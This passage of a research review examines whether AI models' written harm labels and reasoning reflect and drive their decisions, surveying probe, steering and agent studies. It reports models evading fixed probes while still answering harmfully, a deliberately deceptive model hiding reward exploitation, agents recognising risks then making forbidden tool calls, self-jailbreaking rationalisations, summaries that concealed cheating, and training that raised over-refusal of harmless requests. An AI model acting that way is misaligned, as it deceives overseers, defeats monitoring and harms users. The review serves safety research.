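A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 before averaging, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

The researchers started with one model whose refusals they had disabled and another with little safety training. When the probes stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero because the models learned to move their activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but they still gave harmful answers. When the researchers instead adjusted the probes after every update to the model, using the same 1,500 labelled texts each time, harmful answers became much rarer. In a similar experiment on honesty, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

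The safer models rarely refused outright. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other replies were incoherent. The probes penalised signs of harm but didn't specify what a good reply looks like. If such a model also labelled its inputs, it might describe the bomb request as a cooking question. The overseer would then lose a record of the harmful request, even though the answer was safe. The honesty training didn't have this side effect, and those replies remained coherent.

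"Monitorability" in the paper's title means that a new probe can still detect harm or dishonesty after training. For harmfulness, new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the trained models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The researchers fitted and tested these probes on texts from existing datasets, so the result shows that the models still distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, but not that their written reasoning stays informative. The researchers caution that nobody has yet attacked these models with methods designed to get around the probes.

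The experiment suggests that developers may not get sincere labels by rewarding them for matching a fixed probe, because the model could earn the reward by changing its activations to fit the label. Updating the probe would make this harder, but no experiment described here has tested that with labels.

### Reward designs that fit these results

The evidence favours giving the label its own reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) similarly found that using different rewards for answers to different kinds of request worked better than using one general score for all of them. Its model earned a safety score from a moderation classifier on harmful requests and a helpfulness score from a general reward model on harmless and ambiguous ones, and got nothing in either case if the format was wrong. Answers still need their own safety reward, because confessions report misbehaviour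 without preventing it and labels could do the same.

Developers can also keep the reviewer's weights separate from the model's. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used written examples instead of a reward to train a reviewer as a LoRA module, which is switched on only after the model answers. The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. The best reviewer flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed these biases and passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama reading the same responses flagged 46.1%, and the deceptive model reviewing itself flagged none. The reviewer's training examples didn't contain the invented biases, yet its reviews often named them, so it probably drew on what the deceptive model had learned. Dietz, Wale and colleagues trained each version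 only once and reported results from the best of several prompts.

The reviewer is off while the model answers, so training the reviewer can't make the answers worse. The same separation would make a self-label less useful, because a label from a separate module couldn't affect the answer unless software passed it to the model first.

The training data has to include enough harmless and borderline requests, as it did for refusal tokens, but borderline requests help only if the reward distinguishes the right response from the wrong one. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* used ambiguous requests to reduce refusals while keeping the model safe. But Yao and colleagues found that ambiguous inputs raised the hacking rate of their smallest model from 42.6% to 48.1% under the reward that favoured refusals.

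The form of the label also matters if overseers want to apply a threshold. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that when models state their confidence as a number, they mostly use a few values, and give the same ones to correct and incorrect answers. This happens even with the scoring-rule reward of Damani and colleagues. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score. The paper's alternative trains the confidence directly instead of sampling it as text, and had the best accuracy and calibration on maths and coding problems. The probability of a label token also takes a continuous range of values, so it may suit a threshold better than a number the model writes.

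Finally, developers need tests that play no part in the reward. For labels, they could set aside requests that people have labelled and check the model's accuracy on them throughout training. Yao and colleagues suggest examining the replies that earn more reward than the starting model's. If an independent judge rejects a larger share of these than of all replies, failures are contributing disproportionately to the rise in reward. They found this pattern with the first two rewards in the table.

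Developers can check separately whether the reasoning remains useful to a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for this and studied how the results change with more reinforcement learning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and the code for the main measure, so other developers can test their own models. Developers should keep the results out of the reward, because a model can learn to satisfy a test without improving, as happened with the fixed probes.

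## Interventions and probes: does the stated judgement drive the decision?

When a model writes "harmful" and then refuses, the label may have caused the refusal, or the refusal may have been determined before the model wrote anything. Both cases can produce the same log, so researchers have to read the model's activations before it writes the first word, or change the text or the activations and see whether the action changes too.

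Nearly all experiments of this kind used ordinary chains of thought or prompted verdicts, not labels that a model was trained to write, so their results apply to self-labels by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because in each case a model writes something about an input before it acts. But a trained label could have more or less influence on the model's decision than a passing remark in its reasoning.

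### A decision before the first word

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless requests of the kind that models often refuse by mistake. Four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the vote from the activations at the first token of the reasoning.

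The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers, was between 76% and 88%. A classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing, whereas Llama 3 8B's first word in *SDialog* predicted a coming refusal. A trained label at the start of the reasoning could make the hidden information that the probe detected visible, if the model learned to base the label on it.

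Ri and colleagues also placed probes at 20 points along the request itself. The signal was weak for most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, just before the model began to write.

They caution that an early decision is not a fault in itself, since some requests are clear enough to need no deliberation. This applies to only some of their results. In the main test set, Qwen answered 87% of the harmful requests and GPT-OSS refused 45% of the harmless ones, so many of the early decisions were wrong. The models may have decided hard cases too quickly, or a good disguise may have made those cases look easy. A probe that predicts refusals can't distinguish these explanations or show that the early signal causes the refusal.

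### How much the rest of the reasoning matters

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought for each request and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q), averaged over the chains

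The disagreement score is 1 if the eight answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. One dissenting answer out of eight gives 0.44. The average score was below 0.2 in every model after 20% of the reasoning, so all eight answers must have agreed for more than half of the cuts. Disagreement fell further as the researchers kept more of the reasoning.

A little reasoning is therefore usually enough to settle the answer. But that reasoning may itself have influenced the answer, since two chains for the same request could begin differently and lead to different answers. The measure also compares only answers from the same cut. If all eight answers were refusals at the 20% cut and all eight were harmful at the 60% cut, the measure would still be zero at both.

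The researchers also tested the effect of the reasoning as a whole. They sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it did not make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more requests of both kinds, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to keep reasoning after they would normally have stopped made little further difference.

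The most detailed test looked at individual sentences. The researchers took 500 requests, sampled four chains of thought for each and had three frontier models mark every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. They looked for turns, where the text had leaned one way and began to lean the other. For each turn, they sampled 100 final answers from the reasoning up to just before it and 100 from the reasoning up to just after it. The effect of the turn is

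effect = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

where s is +1 if the text turned towards refusal and −1 if it turned towards compliance. A positive effect means that the answers moved the way the text did.

Only 15% to 34% of the chains contained a turn, and 71% to 92% of those turns had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About 74% of the turns came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the turn were of the same kind. A monitor reading such a passage would see the model weighing both sides even though its answer was, in practice, already settled.

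Some of these turns could not have had much effect, however. If 98% of the answers are already refusals, a sentence that turns towards refusal can barely raise that figure, even if it would have mattered earlier. The reasoning in these models seldom affects the decision, but when a turn did have a significant effect, the answers moved in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time.

### What safety training changes

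If models deliberate so little about safety, training might teach them to deliberate more. Ri and colleagues applied six training methods and three methods that only alter the text during reasoning, and measured how often each model answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. The table shows results for four of the nine methods on two of the models.

| Method | Qwen: harmful requests answered | Qwen: harmless requests refused | GPT-OSS: harmful requests answered | GPT-OSS: harmless requests refused |
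|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| Periodic self-check (PSR) | 86.9% | 6.1% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Policy reasoning (STAR-1) | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| Harm assessment (R1-ACT) | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Model's own safe reasoning (ThinkSafe) | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |

Training usually made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Qwen answered far fewer harmful requests after each type of training, but it also refused six or seven times as many harmless ones. But the STAR-1 examples, which had made other reasoning models much safer in their developers' own tests, made GPT-OSS answer nearly three times as many harmful requests.

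Two of these methods resemble self-labels. R1-ACT trains a model to assess the harmfulness of the instruction in its reasoning. Its 959 training examples are all harmful instructions, each followed by a short chain of thought that calls the instruction harmful and then stops. After training, three of the four models answered more harmful requests, and all four refused more harmless ones. The data contained no harmless examples, so it gave the models no chance to learn when to label an instruction "harmless". Ri and colleagues left R1-ACT out of their analysis of how training changes deliberation because it had failed as a defence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the written assessment influenced the answers.

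PSR prompts the model after every 32 tokens of reasoning to label the text so far as harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", software discards those 32 tokens and the model tries again, up to four times. This made no difference to Qwen. Phi answered 32.7% of harmful requests, down from 47.3%, but it refused 70.6% of harmless ones, up from 38.5%. Forcing the model to act on its labels can't help much if the labels don't separate harmful text from harmless text.

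None of the training methods consistently made the reasoning more influential. Methods that trained a model on its own reasoning left the early signal as easy to read as before and made turns rarer, including those that affected the answer. Methods that used reasoning from elsewhere weakened the early signal, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, but did not much change the number of influential turns. So a refusal that is harder to predict from the first token does not necessarily result from the model's reasoning.

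### Steering an early decision

Changing a model's activations can show whether an early signal affects what the model does. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a different choice, whether an agent calls a tool (such as a weather service) or replies without one. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, on two sets of requests. A probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

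They then computed the average activations before requests where the model called a tool, and subtracted the average for requests where it didn't. The result is a vector v that points from "no tool" towards "tool". Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many of 100 decisions flipped at the strongest setting, with reasoning turned on.

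| Model and test | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions flipped. The flips therefore depend on the vector's direction, not just on the disturbance caused by steering.

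Steering changed the model's reasoning as well as its decision. One user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it had no way to play music. With steering, it wrote that the user wanted the song and that it had only the volume tool, so it should set the volume to 100.

Two judge models sorted the changes in reasoning into six types. They agreed on the type for 161 of the decisions that flipped towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the model had either invented facts to support the call or acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 88 of the flips away from a tool call, and in 61 of these the reasoning mostly wavered or grew much longer. So "rationalisation" describes the flips towards a tool call better than the flips away from one.

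These results show that a model can write a plausible justification for a choice that came from outside its reasoning. A self-label could also be such a justification. If steering made a model treat a bomb request as harmless, its label might well change to "harmless" too, and the logged label and action would then agree.

The experiment does not prove that the signal before the first word was decisive, though, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning. Some of the flips may have come from steering the later tokens. The reasoning may also have affected the outcome. With reasoning turned off, the strongest steering flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen's decisions, compared with 26% to 62% with reasoning on. The biased reasoning may have reinforced the steering, or the longer text may just have given the steering more tokens to act on. Steering only the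 last token of the prompt would help to separate these explanations.

### When written reasoning does change the outcome

On difficult questions, models do seem to change their answers as they write. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems that take several steps. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer by using a probe to read its activations, by making it answer immediately, and by using a separate monitor that read only the text.

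On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On the science problems, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A gap near zero means that the answer became clear in the text about as fast as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science problems. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard problems some of its written reasoning lagged behind what the probe could read from its activations.

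One response, to a question about the programming language Python, shows a real change of answer. The probe at first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3 and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. In general, reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisation were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point as in responses where it was high throughout.

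The timing was less consistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider in writing shortly after the probe's output shifted, but it did not do so on science problems. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in writing before the probe's output shifted. These patterns depended on how the researchers defined a shift. A sentence such as "wait, that's wrong" is therefore a fair sign that the model was uncertain during the response, but it does not reliably show when the model's view changed.

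Some safety decisions are probably more like recall, and others more like a science problem. Recognising a plain request for a bomb recipe resembles recall. Working out that five innocent-looking questions together ask for a bomb recipe may take several steps, and a label written before those steps could be little more than a first impression. This is a guess, because Boppana and colleagues didn't test safety decisions.

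In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested whether unsafe answers follow from the reasoning before them. BEAVER is a program that explores a model's most probable answers first and adds up their probabilities to give guaranteed upper and lower limits on the chance that an answer breaks a rule. They used ten prompts designed to draw out toxic text and ten designed to draw out insecure code. For each prompt, they sampled 50 chains of thought from each of two reasoning models, then ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each chain. They certified a case as risky if the lower limit on the chance of a violation was above 10%.

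When a model decided in its chain of thought to refuse toxic text, it usually did refuse. After such a decision, the answer was certified risky in 6 of 103 cases (5.8%) for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and in 9 of 301 (3.0%) for Qwen3 30B. Without such a decision, the rates were 58% and 51%.

The label-action gap could be larger than 5.8% and 3.0%, because only 45 of the 103 cases and one of the 301 were certified safe. A refusal can take so many forms, each with a small probability, that the program often stopped before it had counted enough of them, leaving the case unresolved. Still, the contrast with the other chains suggests that a stated refusal is informative.

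Code answers departed from the reasoning much more often. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 11 of 49 cases (22%) for the distilled model and in 80 of 164 (49%) for Qwen. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the weakness occurs and the final answer included that line, so the mismatch came from an incomplete draft rather than a reversed decision. A "safe" label based on an incomplete plan could mislead an overseer in the same way.

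The most useful result for causal use is that, for the distilled model, 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts and 9 of the 10 code prompts were certified risky after some chains of thought and safe after others. Each prompt stayed the same, so the difference must have come from what the model had written. This is compatible with the resampling results of Ri and colleagues, since the opening of each chain may have settled the decision, but it counts against the stronger view that the decision is always complete before the first word. Qwen3 30B had 5 such prompts on the code task and none on the toxicity task, where only one of its 500 chains led to an answer certified safe, so there was almost no variation to explain.

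### Whether the label matches the internal judgement

A label can have no effect on the action and still be a sincere report of what the model represents. Testing whether a "harmful" label is sincere requires a probe for whether the model recognises harm. Ri and colleagues' probe predicts refusal instead, and a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still be about to answer it. They describe earlier work by Yin and colleagues (2025) on poorly aligned reasoning models, many of which correctly identified harmful requests. The models' activations pointed towards refusal for most of the reasoning, then swung away from it just before the answer. A refusal probe applied at that point would suggest that a "harmful" label was insincere, even though the model had recognised the harm and failed to act on it.

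To check a label about harm, researchers need a probe trained on human judgements of which inputs are harmful. They also need to test the probe on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Otherwise, they cannot tell a probe for harm from one that has only learned to predict refusals.

Even a probe for the right judgement can fail when the form of the label changes. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, or whether a response was safe. For each input, they changed only how the model had to express its verdict. For example, they replaced "Is the proposed answer correct?" with "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", or told the model that "No" would mean correct.

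The researchers trained a simple probe under the ordinary question about correctness, where its AUROC was 0.815. Under the negated question, the AUROC fell to 0.650. For safety, it fell below chance, to 0.480. Someone using that probe to check a model's labels would have concluded that the model no longer distinguished safe from unsafe.

It had not. Jang and colleagues compared the activations for the same input under different instructions. Because the input was the same, the differences had to come from the instructions, and they were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight. If w is the direction the probe reads and the columns of E are those few directions, the corrected probe is

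w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

which removes the part of w that responds to how the model must phrase its verdict. The correction needs no labelled examples. Under the negated question, the corrected probe had an AUROC of 0.802 for correctness and 0.891 for safety, close to the results of probes trained on that question directly. The researchers had not used the negated version of the question being tested to find the directions.

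In another test, the researchers trained the probe on each model's own verdicts, right or wrong, under the ordinary question. They then applied the corrected probe to activations from the negated question, using only inputs where the model's verdict there expressed the opposite judgement. The probe still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953, so the models had kept the judgement but stated it wrongly.

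The error arises in the later layers. Halfway through a model's layers, the uncorrected probe did equally well under the ordinary question, the negated question and the reversed meaning of "No". Nine tenths of the way through, its AUROC was still 0.813 under the ordinary question but had dropped to about 0.64 under the other two. Directions linked to the meaning of the response caused most of the error, while swapping one symbol for another, such as "A" for "Yes", caused hardly any. Developers who train self-labels can therefore choose almost any symbol, but they should avoid negated or reversed meanings, such as a marker that means "not harmless".

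A mismatch between label and activations is weak evidence of concealment on its own, because the model may have failed to express its judgement in the required form. Jang and colleagues tested verdicts elicited by prompting, and in their safety task the model judged finished responses rather than requests. A trained label always has the same form, which should make this mistake rarer.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports a related failure in models that check facts. Each model read a claim with its evidence and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset marks as conflicting, four recent models wrongly chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time, even though the instructions explained the "conflicting" verdict at length and gave three examples of it. With neutral instructions, the rate was 59%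 to 64%.

Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose replies met validity conditions set in advance answered yes on about two thirds of the claims where their own verdict had ignored the conflict, and on less than 12% of the claims where they had rightly chosen a side. The models could recognise conflicts that their verdicts hadn't reflected.

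Xu looked only at text, so this doesn't show that the verdicts were insincere. A narrow question in a new conversation may lead a model to detect something that it missed while choosing among four verdicts. Either way, the practical problem for an overseer is that a self-label from a fixed list can leave out something the same model would report if asked about it directly.

### Where the label goes

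A label can come before, during or after the reasoning, and its position probably affects both its influence and its accuracy. Ri and colleagues found that sampled answers hardly varied once the whole chain of thought was fixed, so a label written at that point may only repeat the conclusion of the reasoning. That would suit an overseer who wants a short summary to log, but the label would have little effect on the decision. A label at the start comes before the part of the reasoning that seems to matter most, so it has more opportunity to affect the decision, but the model has done less reasoning to support it.

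The middle of the reasoning may be a poor place for a label, but the evidence for this may depend on the type of probe used. In all four models of Ri and colleagues, activations for eventual refusals and eventual answers were easy to separate at the first token, much harder in the middle and easier again at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues found a similar dip early in the reasoning of their tool-using models. Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading a single token did little better than chance on long chains of thought, while probes that combined information from many tokens worked well. The dip may therefore be due more to the probes than to the models, with the decision still present in the middle but spread over many tokens.

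Asking a model for a judgement can also make that judgement easier to read from its activations. In Jang and colleagues' experiments on correctness, a probe had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the candidate answer, 0.812 after a question about that answer, and 0.818 just before the verdict. Having to write a label may therefore make a model represent the input more clearly, which could improve its answer even if the label word itself has no effect.

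In Xu's study, the models wrote out an analysis that broke each claim into parts before they gave a verdict. Three of the four then made fewer unjustified choices between "supported" and "refuted", but only about half of the errors disappeared. In the strongest model, most of the improvement came with wrongly labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. None of these experiments moved a trained label while keeping everything else the same.

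### The experiment that would settle it

In these six studies, only R1-ACT comes close to a trained self-label, and nobody replaced its label to see the effect. Everything else tested was either ordinary reasoning (Ri, Esakkiraja, Boppana, Wadhwa and their colleagues) or a verdict requested in a prompt (Jang, Xu and their colleagues). The closest experiment to swapping a trained label is still in *Refusal Tokens*, which blocked category tokens but did not compare different labels on the same request.

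A proper test would take a model trained to write "harmful" or "harmless" before it answers, swap the label, and sample many answers to each request to measure how much the label affects them. With 100 answers under each label, chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.14 on a single request, so small effects would show up only in an average over many requests. A third condition that replaces the label with a meaningless token would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the text.

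The choice of requests matters as much as the number. The most useful are those the model sometimes gives one label and sometimes the other, because both labels are natural for the model and the label is most likely to affect the decision. The test should also include clear requests, with their results reported separately, so that an early and correct decision doesn't count as a failure.

If the model reasons between the label and the answer, the experimenters should run the swap twice. In one run, the model writes new reasoning after the swapped label, which measures the label's total effect. In the other, they keep the original reasoning and change only the label, which measures the label's direct effect. A large effect in the first run and a small one in the second would mean the label works by shaping the reasoning.

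Experimenters can then use steering to test whether an internal signal causes both the label and the action. They would push the activations from "harmful" towards "harmless" at the last token of the request, stop steering, and force the same label as without steering. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests under either label, and steering lowers this to 20% under either label. The internal signal would then control the decision, and the label would be performative. If the refusal rate instead followed the label with or without steering, the label would drive the decision. Experimenters could separately check whether the model's own labels are sincere by comparing them with a probe for harm, read at the end of the request and before the label.

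The results for the two directions of the swap should also stay separate. A model might refuse a harmless request whenever its label is changed to "harmful", but still refuse a harmful request when its label is changed to "harmless". Its average causal use would be about 0.5, which would not show that changing the label can cause a refusal but can't prevent one.

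## Observed behaviour: models that recognise a risk and act anyway

Few researchers have swapped a model's label, but many have compared a model's description of a situation with its actions there. These comparisons don't require access to activations, so they cover commercial models and agents as well as small open models.

### Knowledge, identification and action

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of this kind in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They ran agents in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the results of each tool call, and collected 328 cases where an agent had done something risky. They turned each case into three tests.

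In the knowledge test, the model reads a short summary. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The model passes if it says the agent's behaviour is risky. The identification test works the same way, except that the model reads the full record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and their results. In the execution test, the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. A judge model scores its next actions for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

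| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

Models that identified more risks did not act more safely. GPT-4 was the worst of the nine at identifying risks but the second best at avoiding them, while Llama 3.1 8B identified risks well but avoided them poorly. More capable models did not have a smaller gap between identifying risks and avoiding them.

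The design makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been right every time. The cases also came from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so 13.3% is not an estimate of how often agents act safely in general. The models gave their judgements in a separate conversation, and an agent that had to write the same judgement just before acting might have acted differently.

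Tang and colleagues used the gap to design a remedy. Before an action runs, one call rewrites the record as a short summary, because the models were better at judging summaries. A separate call to the agent's own model then reviews the action. If the reviewer finds a risk, it writes a critique and the agent proposes a new action.

Having a model separately review its own actions raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14% to 69% across eight models. Adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions, without any review, raised it to 45%, more than half of that improvement. The agents were about as helpful with the reviewer as with the guidelines. In tests on GPT-4o mini, most of the benefit came from the first round of review. The models' separate judgements were much safer than their behaviour, even though a model can be lenient towards its own actions.

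### Newer agents

The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as assistants with access to sensitive data such as patient records or passwords. Users asked for data that the assistant was not allowed to retrieve, usually with a jailbreak. Fixed rules, rather than a judge model, determined whether a tool call was forbidden.

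With neutral instructions, Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. But Sonnet made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, the models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. The tasks differ too much from those of Tang and colleagues to show a trend, but the problem clearly persisted.

The "GAP" in the title is a refusal in the model's text combined with a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, 211 of its 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. For Sonnet, the share was 7%. But Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final text, which the model wrote after its tool calls. A model could have fetched the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. These refusals came too late to influence the calls, so they are weak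 evidence about the effect of a label written beforehand.

A second measure in the paper, "risk-acknowledged departure", is closer to a self-label. It covers cases where the model's reasoning mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden call anyway. The researchers treat this measure as exploratory and give no total, partly because it relies on ten fixed text patterns that miss many cases. The nearest figure comes from a separate keyword classifier, which they applied to 254 runs in which Sonnet had made a forbidden call. The classifier found reasoning that acknowledged the risk in 222 of them (87%). Those 222 runs are about 15% of the roughly 1,500 that could have produced such a case.

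The classifier is crude. It assigned 629 of 636 unsafe runs on legal tasks to the same category, perhaps because words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" appear in any legal task.

In one run, the user told Sonnet to play an "evil confidant" who ignores access controls. In its reasoning, Sonnet identified this as a jailbreak and concluded that it should not help bypass security. It then argued that the tools' own access controls could decide whether the user had permission, and tried to read four secrets, including a database password. Software blocked these calls. Another condition had no blocking, and the researchers detected no difference between the two conditions in how often models attempted forbidden calls.

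A model's judgement can help a monitor even when it doesn't stop the model from acting. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI. According to Forkast, a news site, the model's chain of thought often described its strategies as cheating, but its summaries for users played them down or left them out. Monitors that read the reasoning were considerably more reliable than monitors that saw only the actions.

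### Arguing past a recognised risk

Reasoning models can also recognise a risk and answer anyway when they have no tools. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. One model judged whether each answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning had identified the risk. The reasoning had identified it in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

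The researchers then sorted these cases by how the model's reasoning justified answering despite the risk. Each model treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to make the answer acceptable in more than 55% of its cases. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as harmless, for example by supposing that someone asking how to build a bomb could be a student. A label of "harmful" would have been correct in all these cases, but the models had not learned that they should refuse a request with that label.

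Some models produce arguments for answering harmful requests even without a jailbreak designed to provoke them. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that had been further trained to reason about maths, science or code. Before this training, the models answered fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they answered 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of the cases where they answered, their reasoning contained at least one sentence that justified doing so, such as a guess that someone who asked how to steal credit card details was a security professional.

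These models could still tell that the requests were harmful. When asked directly, they called 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, although here too "unsafe" was always the right answer. In more than 85% of the cases with such an argument, the model also said in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

It is less clear that the arguments caused the answers. In the experiments by Ri and colleagues, most changes of direction in the reasoning came after the outcome was practically settled. In 102 cases from one 7-billion-parameter model, Yong and Bach regenerated each sentence that argued for answering until it no longer did. They then measured how the activations changed along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness.

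| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original, argues for answering | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated, doesn't argue for answering | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The original sentences therefore changed the model's internal state in the expected direction. These scores don't show how many final answers would have changed. When the researchers then steered the activations back towards "harmful" after the sentence, the model refused more often. So the perceived harmfulness of a request affects the answer, even late in the reasoning.

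The same kind of sentence can also be harmless. Yong and Bach retrained the model after adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to its 1,000 science and maths examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe replies still followed reasoning that argued for answering. A monitor that flagged every such argument would therefore flag many refusals.

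Mao and colleagues trained models on partly rewritten reasoning. They kept the first part, in which the model recognises the risk, and rewrote only the analysis after it and the plan for the response. For Qwen3 32B, this lowered the average harm score on five safety tests from 39.8 to 6.1, while its average on reasoning tests fell by less than one point. Training on the STAR-1 examples lowered the harm score only to 14.9, and the reasoning average fell by almost nine points. This suggests that developers can teach a model to act on a judgement it already makes.

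### What the sentences look like

Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025) examine such reasoning more closely in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*. They collected the chains of thought that four small reasoning models produced in response to about 500 harmful prompts, and had a larger model tag each of the 52,473 sentences with up to three of 20 behaviours.

| Tag | Number of sentences |
|---|---|
| Details a harmful method or harmful information | 7,221 |
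| Flags the prompt as harmful | 1,563 |
| Notes a risk while detailing harm | 729 |
| Suggests that the user is testing the model | 402 |
| States an intention to comply with a harmful request | 168 |

The models rarely announced that they were going to comply. A monitor for such announcements would have found only 168 sentences, compared with thousands that already contained harmful detail.

The models also differed widely. One flagged the prompt as harmful in 9.4% of its sentences and gave harmful detail in 4.0%. Another of similar size flagged it in 1.3% and gave harmful detail in 20.3%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model that flags requests more often may simply have had better safety training.

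Chacón Menke and colleagues used the tagged sentences to find a direction in the activations for each behaviour. The direction for "flags the prompt as harmful" was active at the start of the reasoning even for safe prompts, then usually faded. They suggest this may reflect an initial check for harm. If so, a probe at that point could detect the check rather than its result, and researchers could wrongly conclude that a "harmless" label was insincere.

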